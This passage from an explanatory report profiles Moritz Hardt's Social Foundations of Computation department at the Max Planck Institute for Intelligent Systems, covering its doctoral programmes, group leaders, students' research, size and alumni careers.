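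MPI-IS also lists all three, but as research groups separate from its six departments. None of them is part of Hardt's department, and he does not direct their research. He and Geiping serve together on the AI Center's steering committee.

### Doctoral programmes

The department recruits its doctoral students through programmes that it shares with other institutions. Hardt asks applicants to apply through one of these programmes rather than directly to him. MPI-IS takes part in four such programmes.

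MPI-IS and the universities of Stuttgart and Tübingen founded the International Max Planck Research School for Intelligent Systems in 2017, as part of the launch of Cyber Valley. MPI-IS and the Swiss university ETH Zurich had set up the Max Planck ETH Center for Learning Systems in 2015, and the ELLIS Institute became an associated partner of the Center in December 2025. The ELLIS network runs a third programme across Europe.

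The newest is the Max Planck Artificial Intelligence Network, which is to support up to 150 students throughout the Max Planck Society. Each student has supervisors at two Max Planck institutes, one in or near machine learning and the other in a field that applies it, according to a press release on the German science news service idw. This could suit a department whose subjects include schools, labour and markets, though the department would have to find its partners at other Max Planck institutes.

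Shared supervision is already normal in the department. Of the 12 doctoral students Hardt listed in October 2026, ten had a second adviser outside the department. Only two of the ten had one in Tübingen, one student with Schölkopf and the other with Robert Williamson, a professor at the university. Three had advisers at ETH Zurich, and the other five in London, Cambridge, Oxford, Lausanne and Toronto.

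## Who joined first, and which research groups followed?

After Celestine Mendler-Dünner, at least three more group leaders joined the department: Ana-Andreea Stoica, Yatong Chen and Dingfan Chen. The department's first doctoral students were publishing with Hardt by 2023, when he was still supervising students he had taken on at Berkeley.

### The first group leader

Mendler-Dünner did her doctorate at ETH Zurich in collaboration with IBM Research, and her work won three prizes for its usefulness to industry. She then spent two years at Berkeley on a Swiss postdoctoral fellowship, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Celestine Mendler-Dünner*. She had helped introduce performative prediction a year before Hardt's appointment, so MPI-IS probably had good reason to credit her with helping to shape the department's direction.

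She led a group in the department for two years. She had started by October 2021, so she probably left in the second half of 2023. In June 2023 she became a fellow of the Elisabeth-Schiemann-Kolleg, a Max Planck Society programme that supports women scientists early in their careers, and MPI-IS still reported it as the department's news (the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Celestine Mendler-Dünner becomes fellow of Elisabeth-Schiemann-Kolleg* (2023)). By May 2024 she was leading the Algorithms and Society group at the ELLIS Institute.

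The new group studies economic incentives, digital labour markets, the use of AI in social science, and connections to law and policy, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Theoretical and practical tools to support a responsible deployment of AI systems*. In a 2024 study, Mendler-Dünner and a co-author examined how fans can get a streaming service to recommend an artist's song more often by adding it to their own playlists. Using a model released by a major streaming platform, they found that fans who controlled less than 0.01 per cent of the training data could amplify the song's recommendations up to 25 times by choosing the right position in each playlist, while recommendations of other artists barely declined.

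Mendler-Dünner has left the department but remains affiliated with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems as an independent research group leader, and she kept writing papers with Hardt and his students. In 2024 she, Hardt and the doctoral student André Cruz used US census data to test how well 16 language models estimate the probability of facts about people. The models' estimates contained useful information, but the models trained to follow instructions were far too confident in them.

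### Group leaders inside the department

Stoica completed her doctorate at Columbia University in 2022 and spent that autumn at Berkeley's Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing. According to her website, she then became a research group leader in Hardt's department, so she arrived no earlier than the end of 2022, and probably in 2023. She already had ties to people around the department through Rediet Abebe, with whom she had co-organised the research initiative Mechanism Design for Social Good since 2019.

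Stoica mainly studies social networks, particularly how their structure can make an algorithm biased. She and two co-authors compared PageRank and HITS, two classic methods of ranking people or web pages by their links. They showed that when people mostly link to others like themselves, HITS pushes a minority further down the ranking than its share of links would suggest. PageRank mostly reproduced the existing distribution of links.

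In Tübingen she also worked on experiments that interfere with each other. Suppose two advertisers are each testing whether their ad makes people click. Each result depends on where the ad appears, which depends on how much the other advertiser bids for the same people. In 2024, Stoica, Vivian Nastl and Hardt modelled this as a game in which each experimenter spends a budget on subjects and tries to minimise the error in their own estimate. Because that goal is hard to analyse, they replaced it with the simpler goal of getting the most valuable sample for the money. They proved that the simpler game has a Nash equilibrium and that, under broad conditions, any such equilibrium is close to one in the original game.

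Stoica has also worked with legal scholars to study whether platforms built on language models act as gatekeepers under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

It is less clear whether Stoica still works in the department. The institute's page *Ana-Andreea Stoica* listed her as a group leader there in November 2024. Her website still did so in June 2026, but it also directed readers to a 2023 conference, so she may not have updated it for years.

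Yatong Chen, who has a doctorate from the University of California, Santa Cruz, was a group leader by March 2025, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (*Yatong Chen*). In 2023, Santa Cruz awarded Chen a fellowship for the final stage of the doctorate, so Chen probably arrived in 2024 or early 2025.

Yatong Chen studies how people respond to algorithms that make decisions about them, and had published on performative prediction with colleagues in the United States. More recently, Chen worked with Cruz, doctoral student Florian Dorner and Fanny Yang of ETH Zurich on a method for improving language models' answers, in which a model produces several answers to a question and a second program, the verifier, helps choose among them. They studied how the verifier's mistakes affect the improvement.

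Dingfan Chen is the third group leader known to have followed Mendler-Dünner, and was in the post by April 2026. Chen has a bachelor's degree from Tübingen and a doctorate from Saarland University and the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security. Chen works on privacy-preserving machine learning, including federated learning, in which many devices or organisations train a shared model without pooling their raw data. Privacy was also the subject that first led Hardt to social questions.

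### Related groups outside the department

MPI-IS uses the title "research group leader" both for people inside departments and for people who run independent groups. Stoica and the two Chens are inside the department, and Yatong Chen's website describes Hardt as the host.

Samira Samadi's group, Human Aspects of Machine Learning, is separate from Hardt's department. She calls herself an independent research group leader, and in April 2026 MPI-IS listed her group and Mendler-Dünner's among 18 research groups outside the departments. Abebe's group, AI & Mechanisms, is at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, according to the institute's *Research Groups* page.

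Tübingen has several teams working on algorithms and society, and Hardt directs one of them. Of the others, only Mendler-Dünner's has a leader who came from Hardt's department.

### The first doctoral students

First papers are the best available guide to which students came first, though a student may arrive a year or more before publishing anything.

By that measure, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo was the first. He had already published with Schölkopf in 2022, and his first paper with Hardt and Mendler-Dünner followed in June 2023. In May 2024 MPI-IS listed him in both Schölkopf's department and Hardt's (*Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo*). The two departments therefore shared him as a student, and he may not have come to Tübingen to work with Hardt.

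He wrote a paper with Hardt and Mendler-Dünner on whether researchers can survey language models instead of people. They gave language models, eventually 39 of them, questions from a US census survey and found that the answers depended heavily on the order and labels of the options. Smaller models, for example, tended to pick the answer labeled "A". A simple classifier could tell the models' answers from real census responses almost perfectly.

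Cruz joined from Feedzai, a financial technology company, where he had worked on fair machine learning. According to his website, a leading machine learning conference accepted his first paper with Hardt, the large comparison of fairness methods, in January 2024. He must therefore have been working with Hardt in 2023.

Three other students published their first papers with Hardt in 2024, according to the list of publications in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Social Foundations of Computation*:

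- Vivian Nastl tested the idea that a model will work better in new places if it uses only facts that cause the outcome, because mere correlations may not hold elsewhere. Across 16 prediction tasks, including ones in health, employment and education, models that used all the available facts were more accurate every time, both in the original setting and in new ones.
- Florian Dorner studied how to spend a limited budget for human labels when comparing two classifiers. Researchers often collect several labels for each example and take a majority vote. Dorner and Hardt proved that it is better to collect a single label for each of a larger number of examples.
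- Guanhua Zhang treated a benchmark made up of many tasks as an election, with the tasks as voters and the models as candidates. Zhang and Hardt found that the more the tasks disagree, the more easily irrelevant changes, such as adding a weak model, can alter the ranking.

Mila Gorecki, who had studied at the University of Tübingen, published a first paper with Hardt in 2025. Gorecki studies how similar different language models' predictions are when organisations use them to make decisions about people.

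These students overlapped with an older group. Hardt lists nine former doctoral students, all of whom finished after his appointment in 2021. Seven graduated in 2022 or 2023, so they almost certainly began their doctorates elsewhere. Tijana Zrnic, for example, earned hers at Berkeley.

Much of the department's early output came from the older group. Juan Perdomo led the study of Wisconsin schools, and Ali Shirali led the work on when individual predictions are worth using. Another former student, Yu Sun, worked with Hardt on a method that briefly trains a language model on about 20 texts similar to a question before the model answers it. The method closed much of the performance gap between a small model and one more than ten times its size.

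### Shared supervision

Cruz and Gorecki are the only two of Hardt's 12 current doctoral students without a second adviser. Dorner and Nastl both belong to the doctoral programme that MPI-IS runs with ETH Zurich. Nastl's advisers are Hardt and the statisticians Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann, and she is also a member of ETH Zurich's statistics group, according to her website.

At least some of the second advisers do research with the students. Dorner wrote the paper on verifiers with Yang, his ETH adviser, and with Yatong Chen and Cruz. Hardt was not an author, although three of the four authors belonged to his department.

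Students without a second adviser also work elsewhere. Cruz spent six months at Harvard in 2025, where Abebe was one of his hosts.

### The size of the department

Hardt and his 12 doctoral students make 13 scientists, well short of the two dozen or so that MPI-IS expected in 2021. If Stoica and the two Chens all still work there, the total is 16, and the department would need eight more postdoctoral researchers or group leaders to reach 24. It also has two administrative staff, who would not count as scientists.

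The comparison is rough. The institute did not say in 2021 whether its target included doctoral students, and without them the department would be much further from it. Hardt's list also may not cover everyone. In January 2025 the institute listed Dorothee Sigg as a doctoral student in the department, but she is not on Hardt's list, perhaps because someone else supervised her. Some of the students he lists may spend much of their time at a second university.

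### Where former members went

Hardt's former doctoral students had the following jobs in November 2026, according to his website:

| Former student | Doctorate | Employer or post |
|---|---|---|
| Lydia Liu | 2022 | Assistant professor, Princeton University |
| John Miller | 2022 | Anthropic |
| Smitha Milli | 2022 | Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| Chloe Hsu | 2023 | Isomorphic Labs, previously Safe Superintelligence |
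| Juan Perdomo | 2023 | Assistant professor, New York University |
| Yu Sun | 2023 | OpenAI; incoming assistant professor, University of Washington |
| Tijana Zrnic | 2023 | Assistant professor, Stanford University |
| Frances Ding | 2024 | Meta |
| Ali Shirali | 2025 | Voleon, an investment firm |

Six of the nine work for companies, four of them at Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which develop large language models. The other three are assistant professors, and Sun is due to become a fourth. Some took less direct routes than the table suggests. For example, Zrnic was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford and worked at an AI start-up before joining the Stanford faculty in winter 2026, according to Stanford MS&E's *Tijana Zrnic joins MS&E as Assistant Professor*.

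Most or all of these nine began at Berkeley, so their careers are a poor guide to what students who started in Tübingen will do. None of the 12 current students has graduated.

Hardt also lists eight former interns, but five of them worked with him between 2014 and 2017, before the department existed. The other three came in 2022 or later. Gary Cheng co-founded Amplify Renewables, and Sílvia Casacuberta Puig is a doctoral student at Stanford. Olawale Salaudeen, who built the ImageNot dataset with Hardt, works at Microsoft Research and is due to become an assistant professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign.
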